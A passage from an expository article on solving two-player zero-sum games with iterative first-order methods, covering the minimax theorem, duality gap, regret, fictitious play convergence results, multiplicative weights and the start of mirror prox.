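# Solving two-player zero-sum games with first-order methods: convergence rates and the structure of the payoff matrix

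## Zero-sum games as bilinear saddle-point problems

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. When each player has a finite list of actions, a single table of numbers, the payoff matrix, describes the whole game. John von Neumann laid the foundation for the theory of such games in 1928 with the minimax theorem. The problem of computing good strategies has since arisen in linear programming, classifier training and poker programs. Some of these games have payoff matrices so large that standard exact solvers run out of memory or time. Iterative methods are used instead. They start from an arbitrary pair of strategies and improve it step by step, using little more than products of the matrix with vectors. The number of steps and the amount of computation per step depend on the method and the matrix.

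### The game and its strategy sets

Let A be a matrix with m rows and n columns. One player, the minimiser, picks a column j. The other, the maximiser, picks a row i at the same time, and the minimiser then pays the maximiser the entry Aᵢⱼ. Both may randomise. The minimiser's strategy is a list x of n probabilities, the maximiser's a list y of m probabilities, and the expected payment is yᵀAx, the sum of yᵢAᵢⱼxⱼ over all pairs of actions. The set of all probability distributions over a finite list of actions is a simplex: a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three. With X and Y for the two strategy sets, the problem reads

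min over x in X, max over y in Y, of yᵀAx.

This is called a bilinear saddle-point problem because the payoff is bilinear and a solution is a saddle point of the payoff. Bilinear means linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x.

Rock-paper-scissors gives the smallest interesting matrix, with the maximiser's actions as rows and the minimiser's as columns:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
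| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

X and Y can be any sets that are convex (containing the segment between any two of their points) and compact (closed and bounded), not just simplices. Convexity ensures that an average of strategies is also a strategy, and compactness ensures that a best reply exists. Games played in turns, such as poker, also have this form, with polytopes as strategy sets.

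The other common choice is the Euclidean unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1. If x ranges over a ball, y ranges over a simplex, and each row of A is a data point multiplied by its label, then, up to a change of sign, the minimiser looks for the linear classifier with the widest margin, while the maximiser puts weight on the points that the classifier handles worst. The problem is degenerate when both sets are balls, because (0, 0) is a solution for every matrix, as Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2025) note in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*. Researchers therefore add a known function of x and y to the payoff, as linear regression requires, or move the balls away from the origin.

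### The minimax theorem

Suppose the minimiser announces x first. The maximiser then chooses the best reply, so the payoff is the maximum over y of yᵀAx. On a simplex this is the largest entry of Ax, because a weighted average of the entries cannot exceed the largest. Minimising this payoff over x gives the min-max value. If the maximiser announces first, the same reasoning gives the max-min value, which is never larger than the min-max value. For a general function the two can differ. For example, if f(x, y) = (x − y)² with x and y between 0 and 1, a minimiser who moves second can choose x = y for a payoff of 0, but one who moves first can do no better than x = 1/2, which gives a payoff of 1/4.

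Von Neumann proved that the two values are equal for yᵀAx on simplices, so neither player is worse off for announcing a strategy first. Their common value v is the value of the game. Later versions extend the result to any convex compact X and Y, and to any continuous payoff that is convex in x and concave in y. Equality fails in the example above because (x − y)² is convex in y rather than concave.

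In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) says that Loomis's short proof for the matrix case deserves to be better known. The proof is by induction on m + n. Let x attain the min-max value v and let y attain the max-min value u, so that u ≤ yᵀAx ≤ v. If every entry of Ax equals v and every entry of Aᵀy equals u, then u = yᵀAx = v. Otherwise, suppose entry k of Ax is strictly below v (the argument is similar if an entry of Aᵀy is strictly above u). Deleting row k of A leaves a smaller game, which has a value w by induction, and w ≤ u because the maximiser has lost an option. If w were less than v, the minimiser could shift a little weight from x towards an optimal strategy of the smaller game. Every remaining row would then drop below v, and row k would stay below v if the shift were small enough. This contradicts v being the min-max value. Hence v = w ≤ u ≤ v,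 so u = v.

### The duality gap

An iterative method rarely lands on an exact solution, so it needs a measure of error. The standard one is the duality gap:

gap(x, y) = (max over y′ in Y of y′ᵀAx) − (min over x′ in X of yᵀAx′).

The first term is the loss from x against the best reply, which is at least v. The second is the payoff from y against the best reply, which is at most v. The gap is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when both strategies are optimal. The pair is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating alone. A pair with gap at most ε is an ε-equilibrium. Some papers instead define an ε-equilibrium as a pair at which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) state in *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a gap of at most ε implies this second condition, which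 in turn implies a gap of at most 2ε. The difference does not affect any rate of convergence.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose uniformly, Ax and Aᵀy are both the zero vector, so the gap is 0. Now suppose the minimiser plays rock too often, with x = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and the maximiser always plays rock. Then Ax = (0, 1/4, −1/4), so the best reply to x is paper, which earns 1/4. The minimiser could also switch to paper and collect 1 against constant rock, so the smallest entry of Aᵀy is −1. The gap is therefore 1/4 + 1 = 5/4. The expected payment at this pair is still 0, the value of the game, so the current payoff is a poor measure of the strategies' quality. The gap is a better measure, and on simplices it is easy to compute from the largest entry of Ax and the smallest entry of Aᵀy, without knowing v.

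### Regret, and why averages converge

Many of the methods treat the game as one that the players repeat for T rounds, adjusting as they go. In round t they play xₜ and yₜ. A player's regret is the amount by which the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have beaten the strategies actually played:

- minimiser's regret: R₁ = Σ yₜᵀAxₜ − (min over x of Σ yₜᵀAx)
- maximiser's regret: R₂ = (max over y of Σ yᵀAxₜ) − Σ yₜᵀAxₜ

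Add the two lines. The payments actually made, Σ yₜᵀAxₜ, cancel. By linearity, Σ yᵀAxₜ equals T·yᵀAx̄, where x̄ is the average of the minimiser's strategies, and Σ yₜᵀAx equals T·ȳᵀAx in the same way. What remains is

R₁ + R₂ = T · gap(x̄, ȳ).

So the gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the regrets divided by the number of rounds. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) conclude in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* that the sum of the regrets cannot be negative, because the gap cannot be. For payoffs that are convex in x and concave in y but not bilinear, a linearised form of the regrets gives only an upper bound on the gap.

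The identity turns any regret bound into a convergence rate. If each player's regret is O(√T), the gap is O(1/√T), and O(1/ε²) rounds are enough to reach an ε-equilibrium. If the sum of the regrets stays below a constant, O(1/ε) rounds are enough.

When the sum of the players' regrets is small relative to the number of rounds, their average strategies have a small duality gap, but the strategies they play in any single round may not. Suppose the minimiser plays rock, paper, scissors in three successive rounds while the maximiser plays paper, scissors, rock. The maximiser wins every round. The minimiser's regret is 3 and the maximiser's is −3, so the sum is 0, and both average strategies are uniform, which is an exact equilibrium. The pair played in each round, however, has a gap of 2, the largest possible in this game. The literature therefore distinguishes the average iterate (x̄, ȳ) from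 the last iterate, the pair played in the latest round.

### The link to linear programming

A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The minimiser in a matrix game chooses a probability distribution x to make the largest entry of Ax as small as possible. This can be written as an LP that minimises a number v subject to every entry of Ax being at most v. The maximiser's problem is the dual of this program, and the duality theorem of linear programming implies that the two optimal values are equal, which is the minimax theorem.

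Reducing linear programs to zero-sum games is harder than the reverse. A linear program maximises cᵀx subject to Mx ≤ b and x ≥ 0, and its dual minimises bᵀy subject to Mᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0. In 1951 George Dantzig combined the two into a game whose payoff matrix has the block rows (0, M, −b), (−Mᵀ, 0, c) and (bᵀ, −cᵀ, 0). The game is symmetric between the players, so its value is 0. An optimal strategy has three parts (y, x, s), where s is the probability of the last action. If s is positive, x/s and y/s solve the two programs. If s is zero and the last row is slack, at least one of the programs has no feasible solution. But if s is zero and the last row is tight, the strategy provides neither a solution nor a proof that one of the programs is infeasible.

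*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) calls the minimax theorem and LP duality equivalent "in a very strong sense", but notes that the converse requires care about feasibility. Von Stengel points out that the extra assumption Dantzig needed to exclude the uninformative case is enough to prove LP duality by itself, so the classical argument does not need the game. Ilan Adler repaired the reduction in 2013, and von Stengel gives another repair that adds one row to Dantzig's matrix. With these repairs, a solver for matrix games can also solve linear programs.

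An LP solver is not the best choice for every game. Most solvers use either the simplex method (unrelated to the strategy set of the same name), which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, or an interior-point method, which moves through its interior. The number of iterations in an interior-point method grows only with log(1/ε), but each iteration requires solving a system of linear equations. In *Coordinate Methods for Matrix Games* (2020), Carmon, Jin and colleagues wrote that solving this system takes at least on the order of min(m, n)² operations with the methods then known. For a game with a million actions on each side, that is on the order of 10¹² operations per iteration.

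LP solvers often run out of memory before they run out of time, because they usually factorise a matrix to solve the equations, and the factors can have far more nonzero entries than the original. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that factorisations can take one to two orders of magnitude more memory than the problem data, whereas multiplying the matrix by a vector takes almost none. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, tested the commercial solver Gurobi on eleven linear programs with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzeros. Its interior-point code solved three and exceeded the 1-terabyte memory limit on the other eight. The simplex codes needed less memory but solved only three within six days. These programs did not come from games, but games have the same problem, because the payoff matrix usually makes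 up most of the LP. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, add that most one-shot matrix games have no zero entries to leave out of storage, and that LP solvers need the full matrix written out even when a program could compute any entry on demand from the rules of the game.

LP solvers keep one clear advantage, precision. In *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) name tasks for which an approximate equilibrium is not good enough, such as computing strategies that remain rational after an opponent's mistake.

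### Two ways to count the cost

A first-order method accesses the game only through gradients. The gradient of yᵀAx is Aᵀy with respect to x and Ax with respect to y. A single query, called a matvec (short for matrix-vector multiplication), returns both vectors, which are all the information the method can get about the current pair (x, y). For each player, one of these vectors gives the expected payoff of each of that player's actions against the opponent's current mixed strategy.

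The black-box model measures a method by counting matvecs and treats all other computation as free. It goes back to work by Nemirovski and Yudin in the 1970s and early 1980s. *Convex Optimization* (2014) explains that the model is appealing because ignoring everything except queries lets theorists prove matching upper and lower bounds.

The other way is to count arithmetic operations. Computing Ax or Aᵀy takes about one multiplication and one addition per nonzero entry of A, so a matvec takes on the order of nnz(A) operations, where nnz(A) is the number of nonzeros. A full 10,000 × 10,000 matrix has 10⁸ nonzeros. A matrix of the same size with ten nonzeros per row has 10⁵, so each matvec takes a thousandth as many operations, although the number of matvecs may be the same. The total also includes whatever the method does between queries.

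Methods can rank differently under the two counts. An algorithm may use fewer matvecs by doing heavy computation between them. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026), in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, caution that their reduction in matvecs does not immediately imply a reduction in running time or memory. Conversely, a randomised method that reads one row and one column per step may take many more steps and still finish sooner. nnz(A) is also an imperfect measure. Carmon and colleagues object that it jumps when a zero entry becomes tiny but nonzero, so it does not reflect how simple a "nearly sparse" matrix can be.

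### Norms that set the scale

Multiplying every entry of A by ten makes every duality gap ten times larger but leaves the optimal strategies unchanged, so an error of 0.01 is meaningful only relative to the size of the payoffs. Running-time bounds therefore depend on the ratio L/ε, where L is a norm of A suited to the strategy sets. For the three standard pairs of sets, L is the largest payoff, in absolute value, that any pair of strategies can produce. L also bounds how fast the gradients can change as the players change their strategies, and the convergence proofs use this bound.

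| Minimiser's set, maximiser's set | L | Rock-paper-scissors | n-by-n matrix of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| simplex, simplex | largest entry in absolute value | 1 | 1 |
| ball, simplex | largest Euclidean length of a row | √2 | √n |
| ball, ball | spectral norm: the most by which A can stretch a vector | √3 | n |

Most papers rescale the game so that L = 1 and state their bounds in ε alone. Such bounds do not carry over from one geometry to another, because the same matrix can be n times larger in one norm than in another (see the last column of the table).

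Even within one geometry, the norm of A depends partly on how the payoffs are represented. On simplices, adding a constant to every entry of A shifts the value of the game by that constant and leaves every duality gap unchanged. Subtracting 1 from payoffs that run from 0 to 2 therefore halves L, but it also fills in the zeros of a sparse matrix, which makes each matrix-vector product slower.

### What proofs and benchmarks can establish

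A convergence proof gives an upper bound on the number of steps a method needs to reach gap ε on any game in some class. The bound has to cover the worst game in the class, so it may be far too pessimistic for the others. A lower bound shows that every algorithm of some kind needs at least a certain number of steps on some game. A lower bound for deterministic methods therefore does not apply to randomised ones. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) calls an algorithm optimal when the two bounds agree up to a constant factor independent of ε, which describes its worst case and not its speed on a given game. A benchmark measures that speed directly, but only for the games, code, hardware and accuracy tested. For picking an algorithm, *Optimization in Theory and Practice* considers computational experience on similar problems a more reliable guide than complexity bounds.

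## Convergence proofs for the oldest methods: fictitious play and multiplicative weights

George W. Brown proposed the first iterative method for zero-sum games in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951 under the name fictitious play. In each round of a repeated game, each player chooses a single action that is a best reply to the average of the opponent's past actions. The method has no step size to tune. For each available action, a player stores the sum of its payoffs against the opponent's past actions. The maximiser plays the action with the largest total, and the minimiser plays the one with the smallest.

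### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

Rock-paper-scissors is a symmetric game, which means that swapping the players only changes the sign of the payoffs. If both players break ties in the same way, they choose the same action in every round, and one list of totals serves for both. The duality gap of their average strategies is then twice the largest total divided by the number of rounds t. Suppose that ties go to rock before paper and to paper before scissors:

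| Round | Both play | Totals afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2 | paper | −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | paper | −2, 1, 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | paper | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5 | scissors | −2, 0, 2 | 4/5 |
| 6 | scissors | −1, −1, 2 | 2/3 |
| 7 | scissors | 0, −2, 2 | 4/7 |
| 8 | scissors | 1, −3, 2 | 1/2 |
| 9 | scissors | 2, −4, 2 | 4/9 |

The gap sometimes rises, as it does in round 4, but it trends downward. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas for this sequence. The players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, so the r-th run ends in round r². The largest total never falls, and it rises by at most one per run. After 9k² rounds it equals 2k, so the gap is 4/(9k), or 0.44 after 9 rounds and 0.044 after 900. The gap therefore shrinks like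 1/√t, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

### Robinson's theorem

Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the gap of the averages tends to zero in every matrix game, however the players break ties. Let D(t) be t times the gap after t rounds, that is, the maximiser's largest total minus the minimiser's smallest total. The proof shows by induction on the size of the matrix that, for every ε > 0, D(t) eventually stays below εt.

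We divide the play into blocks of t* rounds and write a for the largest absolute value of an entry of A. If every action of both players is a best reply at some point in a block, then each total equals the best one at some point in that block. No total changes by more than a per round, so by the end of the block all of a player's totals lie within 2at* of each other, and D is at most 4at*, no matter how large it was before. Otherwise, some action is never a best reply during the block, and the players behave exactly as they would on the smaller matrix without that action. By induction, D then grows by less than εt*/2 over the block if the blocks are long enough. Adding up this growth over the blocks since the last one in which every action was a best reply gives D(t) ≤ 4at* + εt/2, which is below εt once t exceeds 8at*/ε.

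Robinson did not state a rate, but her induction implies one. Each row or column added back to the matrix multiplies the required number of rounds by a factor of order 1/ε. Growing a single entry into an m-by-n matrix takes m + n − 2 additions, so the gap is O(t^(−1/(m+n−2))). For rock-paper-scissors the bound is O(t^(−1/4)), far slower than the true rate. For a 10-by-10 game it is O(t^(−1/18)), so halving it takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

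The theorem also covers a version in which the players move in turn, each reacting to the other's latest choice. Robinson remarked that this version seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the process Brown defined in 1951 differs from the modern one in a similar way, in the order in which players update their beliefs.

The average strategies may not converge even when the gap does. In the game whose rows are (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4), any weight between 1/4 and 3/4 on the first row is optimal for the maximiser. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games like this one, in which a player's optimal strategies fill a region of the simplex and all of them use every action. If the player starts without prior beliefs, the average strategy approaches the region but never converges to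 a point in it, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

### Karlin's conjecture and the identity matrix

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at rate O(t^(−1/2)) in every zero-sum game, with a constant that may depend on the game. The conjecture was plausible because simulations were consistent with it and several related methods have the same rate. In 1998 Harris proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at the faster rate 1/t.

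Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted the version of the conjecture that lets players break ties arbitrarily. In their game, each player names a number from 1 to n, and the minimiser pays 1 if the numbers match, so A is the identity matrix. Each player's totals count how often the opponent has named each number, so the maximiser names the opponent's most frequent number and the minimiser names the opponent's least frequent one. All totals are whole numbers, so ties occur constantly.

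For n = 3, suppose the maximiser has named all three numbers equally often while the minimiser has favoured number 3, so that D(t) = g. The maximiser now repeats 3 while the minimiser names 1 and 2 until the minimiser's three counts are equal. This takes 3g rounds and leaves D unchanged. Then both players use only 1 and 2 until the maximiser's counts are equal again, which takes 6g rounds. In these rounds they are playing the two-number game, and with the worst choices at ties D grows by about √g. Each cycle therefore adds about √g to D in about 9g rounds, so D grows like t^(2/3) and the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). Nesting this game inside the four-number game gives t^(−1/4), and n numbers give t^(−1/n).

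The argument relies on an adversary who can break ties differently at different times, always in the most harmful way. Daskalakis and Pan ran preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, on the same matrices and on random ones, and the results were consistent with the square-root rate. The weaker conjecture, in which players follow a fixed tie-breaking rule or never face a tie, remained open for another eleven years.

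### Slow games without ties

Wang disproved the weaker conjecture with a 10-by-10 game in which the gap is at least a constant times t^(−1/3). The only tie occurs in round 1, when all totals are zero. The matrix contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors, coupled by small payoffs, and a tenth action that the players use only in the first round to set up the right totals. Play cycles through the three copies, staying in each for a while. While one copy is in use, the coupling changes the totals of the other two, so that each copy resumes as if it had been partly restarted. The k-th visit lasts on the order of k² rounds and raises the largest total by order k. After k visits, the largest total is of order k² and the number of rounds is of order k³.

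Wang found the coupling payoffs by a brute-force computer search. His formulas give a gap of about 0.0011 after 38 million rounds, compared with 0.0002 for ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Although the rates differ, the slower one is worse by a modest factor in this game at accuracies that matter in practice.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended the result by constructing, for each whole number k ≥ 2, a symmetric game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap is Θ(t^(−1/k)), meaning that it lies between two constant multiples of t^(−1/k). The construction uses 11 actions for t^(−1/3), 20 for t^(−1/4) and 31 for t^(−1/5). A separate 7-by-7 game also has rate t^(−1/3) and is smaller than Wang's. After a prescribed first action, every best reply is unique, so tie-breaking does not affect the result. They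 developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified proofs.

The construction makes the largest total, called the height, grow quickly relative to the number of rounds. It starts from rock-paper-scissors, with play divided into phases that each contain one run of each action. Phase q lasts 9q + 18 rounds and raises the height by one. After q phases, the height is of order q and the number of rounds t is of order q², so the height divided by t is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/2).

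Added actions let the players return to shorter phases. In stage q of the enlarged game, the players run phases q through 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors, which takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the height by q. They then play the added actions for another q² or so rounds. This returns the differences among the totals of rock, paper and scissors to what they were at the start of phase q + 1, but does not lower the height. Best replies depend only on differences between totals, so the next stage begins with phase q + 1 instead of the much longer phase 2q. After q stages, the height is of order q² and the time t is of order q³, so the gap shrinks like 1/q, which is now t^(−1/3).

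The construction can be repeated with the enlarged game in place of rock-paper-scissors. Each repetition raises both powers of q by one. At order k, the height grows as q^(k−1) and the time t as q^k, so the gap is still of order 1/q, which is now t^(−1/k).

All of this has to happen through best replies to a fixed matrix. One added action marks the end of a stage. Its payoffs copy those of the action that leads at the start of each phase, plus a correction for the number of phases left, so its total overtakes the others only when the last phase is over. The reset actions come in two groups. Playing the first group lowers all the old totals, which keeps the old actions out of use, and playing the second raises them to their targets. In a symmetric game, though, the amount a reset action adds to an old action's total is the negative of the amount the old action adds to the reset action's total.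 The proof therefore needs a single set of payoffs that, in every stage, restores the old totals and brings in the reset actions at the right moments.

Therefore, no exponent greater than zero works for all games. It is still not known how fast the worst-case exponent shrinks as the number of actions per player, n, grows. The new games have exponents of order 1/√n, while Robinson's argument guarantees an exponent of at least 1/(2n−2).

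### Matrices with the square-root rate

Karlin's rate does hold for some families of matrices. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves it for diagonal matrices with positive diagonal entries, if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. The gap is O(M/√t), where M is the largest entry, and the bound does not depend on the number of actions. The identity matrix belongs to this family. With ten actions, halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds under a fixed order and about a thousand times as many under Daskalakis and Pan's tie-breaking rule.

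The proof again tracks D(t). Under a fixed order of preference, play on a diagonal matrix falls into cycles of two phases. D rises by at most a constant in each cycle, and each cycle lasts at least as many rounds as the value of D when it starts. Reaching D = s therefore takes at least on the order of s cycles, with lengths that grow up to s, for a total of at least order s² rounds. For the identity matrix, Abernethy and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order 1/(n√t), so the dependence on t is exact.

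The other family generalises rock-paper-scissors to n actions arranged in a circle. Each action loses to the next one and draws with every action that is not its neighbour. The size of the loss may differ from pair to pair. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved the square-root rate for these games in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025). Their proof allows any tie-breaking rule, provided both players use the same one and start from the same strategy.

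Both families are very sparse, with one or two nonzero entries per row, but sparsity is not known to be the reason for the rate. The exponent does not depend on the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying A by a positive constant leaves every best reply unchanged. It depends on how the entries are arranged, and no one has a general description of the arrangements that give the square-root rate.

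Another option is to change the algorithm. Fictitious play moves the average strategies a fraction 1/(t+1) of the way towards the current best replies. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the fraction that makes the new gap as small as possible. On rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, this moves both players to 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, where paper and scissors tie as best replies. If the tie goes to paper, the best fraction is zero and the method is stuck. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore impose a small minimum step, and prove that the gap after T rounds is O(1/T), with a constant that depends on the matrix. In their experiments on random n-by-n games, the gap fell roughly like n/T. *Optimism Without Regularization* studies a variant of fictitious play that gives the latest round extra weight. It proves that the players' total regret stays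 bounded in 2-by-2 games, and leaves open whether this holds in larger games.

Experiments in *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) suggest that the same holds in higher dimensions. The variant's regret stayed constant on three classes of larger games, while the regret of standard fictitious play grew to roughly √T.

### From best replies to multiplicative weights

Fictitious play is hard to analyse because a player who always chooses the action with the best record can do very badly against an arbitrary opponent. Suppose a player has two actions, which earn (1/2, 0) in round 1 and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). From round 2 on, the action with the better record earns 0 in every round. Playing either action throughout would have earned about T/2 over T rounds, so the regret grows in proportion to T. Robinson's theorem shows that regret cannot keep growing this fast when both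 players use fictitious play, but the general link between regret and the duality gap gives no convergence rate.

The trouble comes from the jumps. A tiny change in the totals can move all of a player's weight from one action to another. Adding a penalty for concentrated strategies, called a regulariser, removes the jumps. Let Gⱼ be the total loss of the minimiser's action j so far, which is entry j of Aᵀ(y₁ + … + yₜ). Fictitious play chooses x to minimise Σ Gⱼxⱼ. The regularised version minimises

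Σ Gⱼxⱼ + (1/η) Σ xⱼ log xⱼ

over the simplex, where η > 0 is the step size. The second sum is the negative entropy of x. It is smallest when x is uniform and largest when all the weight is on one action. At the minimum, the derivative Gⱼ + (1 + log xⱼ)/η must be the same for every j, a condition that *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games* (2024) works out in full. Hence xⱼ is proportional to exp(−ηGⱼ).

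In the multiplicative weights method, the player multiplies the weight of action j by exp(−η × its latest loss) after each round, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The maximiser does the same with a plus sign. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the totals after nine rounds were 2, −4 and 2. Fictitious play puts all the weight on rock, which the tie-breaking rule selects. With η = 0.1, multiplicative weights gives about 0.39 to rock, 0.22 to paper and 0.39 to scissors. As η grows, multiplicative weights approaches fictitious play.

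Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) applied multiplicative weights to repeated games, building on work by Littlestone and Warmuth. Arora, Hazan and Kale's *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) compares the method to fictitious play and collects many similar algorithms from different fields.

### The regret bound and the number of steps

The standard proof tracks the sum of the unscaled weights. Assume for now that every loss lies between 0 and 1, and let W be the sum of exp(−ηGⱼ) over the n actions. At the start all totals are zero, so W = n. In a round with strategy x and loss vector ℓ, W is multiplied by

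Σ xⱼ exp(−ηℓⱼ) ≤ Σ xⱼ(1 − ηℓⱼ + η²ℓⱼ²) ≤ 1 − η xᵀℓ + η² ≤ exp(−η xᵀℓ + η²).

The first inequality uses e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z² for z ≥ 0, the second uses ℓⱼ ≤ 1, and the last uses 1 + z ≤ e^z. If the player's total loss over T rounds is P, then W is at most n·exp(−ηP + η²T) at the end. W is also at least exp(−ηG), where G is the total loss of the best single action, because that action's weight is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

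regret = P − G ≤ (log n)/η + ηT.

*Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) states the bound in this form. The first term is the regret from starting at a uniform strategy with a small step size, and the second is the regret from taking steps that are too large. The two terms are equal at η = √((log n)/T), where the total regret is at most 2√(T log n). The bound holds however the opponent plays.

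In a matrix game whose entries lie between −L and L, shifting the losses and dividing them by 2L brings them into the range from 0 to 1. The minimiser's regret is therefore at most 4L√(T log n), and the maximiser's at most 4L√(T log m). Their sum, divided by T, is the gap of the average strategies. With N for the larger of m and n,

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ 8L√((log N)/T),

so 64L² log N/ε² rounds are enough for an ε-equilibrium. This is O(log N/ε²) when the payoffs are scaled to L = 1. The constant 64 is not the best possible, but the form of the bound matters more. Going from a thousand actions to a million only doubles the number of rounds, whereas one more digit of accuracy multiplies it by a hundred. For fictitious play, by contrast, the general bound has the number of actions in the exponent.

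*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that the same order of bound holds if only one player uses multiplicative weights and the other best responds to the current strategy xₜ in each round. The best-responding player earns at least as much as any fixed strategy would have, so that player's regret is never positive and the bound depends only on the other player's regret.

The argument also gives a second proof of the minimax theorem, as Freund and Schapire observed. The gap is at least the min-max value minus the max-min value, and the method makes the gap arbitrarily small, so the two values must be equal.

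The step size above requires knowing T in advance, and it shrinks as T grows. With a constant step size, the bound (log n)/η + ηT grows linearly with T, so it does not guarantee convergence. This bound can be too loose when both players use the same method. *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* considers players who update in turn, as Brown's did.

*Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (2026) shows that when both players run multiplicative weights in this way, their total regret grows at most like log T, so the gap of the averages falls almost as fast as 1/T. Lazarsfeld and colleagues found that, even with simultaneous updates, gradient descent with a large enough constant step size has regret O(√T) on their generalised rock-paper-scissors games, for almost every starting strategy shared by both players. Gradient descent uses half the squared length of x as its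 regulariser in place of negative entropy. These results all concern average strategies, not those played in single rounds.

The two methods also differ in how much computation each round takes. A player in fictitious play uses one action at a time, so updating the totals requires adding only one row and one column of A. For a dense 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, that is 20,000 entries. Multiplicative weights gives every action some weight, so each round needs a full matrix-vector product, which reads all 10⁸ entries. Fictitious play can complete about 5,000 rounds in the time that takes. It may therefore reach a given accuracy with much less arithmetic on matrices where it converges at the square-root rate, but only multiplicative weights has a useful bound for matrices outside the known families.

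## Convergence proofs at rate 1/T: mirror prox, smoothing and optimism

The regret bound for multiplicative weights holds against every opponent, even one who chooses each round's payoffs adversarially. The player's task is easier when the opponent runs the same algorithm, because both strategies then move in small steps and each round's payoffs resemble the last round's. Methods that exploit this resemblance shrink the gap at rate 1/T instead of 1/√T, so one more digit of accuracy takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred.

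### Why looking ahead helps

In the simplest example, x and y are unconstrained real numbers rather than points in simplices, and the payoff is xy, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Gradient descent-ascent with step size η updates both players simultaneously, moving (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The squared distance to the equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so the iterates spiral outwards for every η. According to *Smooth Monotone Stochastic Variational Inequalities and Saddle Point Problems* (2022), the original convergence claims for one version of gradient descent-ascent were wrong.

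The problem is that each player responds to a position that the opponent is about to leave. If they could instead respond to each other's next position, the updates would be x′ = x − ηy′ and y′ = y + ηx′, and the squared distance to the equilibrium would shrink by a factor of 1 + η² at each step. This step is implicit because the new point appears on both sides of the equations. On general strategy sets, finding that point requires solving a regularised game.

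In 1976 Galina Korpelevich proposed the extragradient method, which approximates the implicit step. The players first take an ordinary gradient step to a trial point. They then go back to where they started and step again, this time with the gradient from the trial point. In the example, this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η is below 1. From (1, 0) with η = 1/2, the three kinds of step give:

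| Step | New point | Squared distance to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| gradient descent-ascent | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| implicit | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.80 |
| extragradient | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.81 |

Nemirovski (2004), in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities*, explained why one trial point is enough. With implicit steps, the average iterate converges at rate 1/T. To find the implicit point, one can guess it, compute the gradient at the guess, step from the starting point with that gradient, and use the result as the next guess. If the step size is small enough, each repetition brings any two guesses closer by a factor of at least √2, so the guesses converge quickly to the implicit point. Nemirovski proved that two repetitions are enough to preserve the 1/T rate, and the resulting algorithm is mirror prox. Korpelevich's method is its Euclidean case, and even there the 1/T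 rate for the average appeared to be new.

### Mirror prox and its proof

Write z = (x, y) for a pair of strategies and g(z) = (Aᵀy, −Ax) for the gradient map, with the minus sign so that both players descend. Mirror prox needs a distance-generating function r, such as negative entropy or half the squared length. Its Bregman divergence from z to w is the height of r at w above the tangent to r at z:

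V(z, w) = r(w) − r(z) − ⟨∇r(z), w − z⟩,

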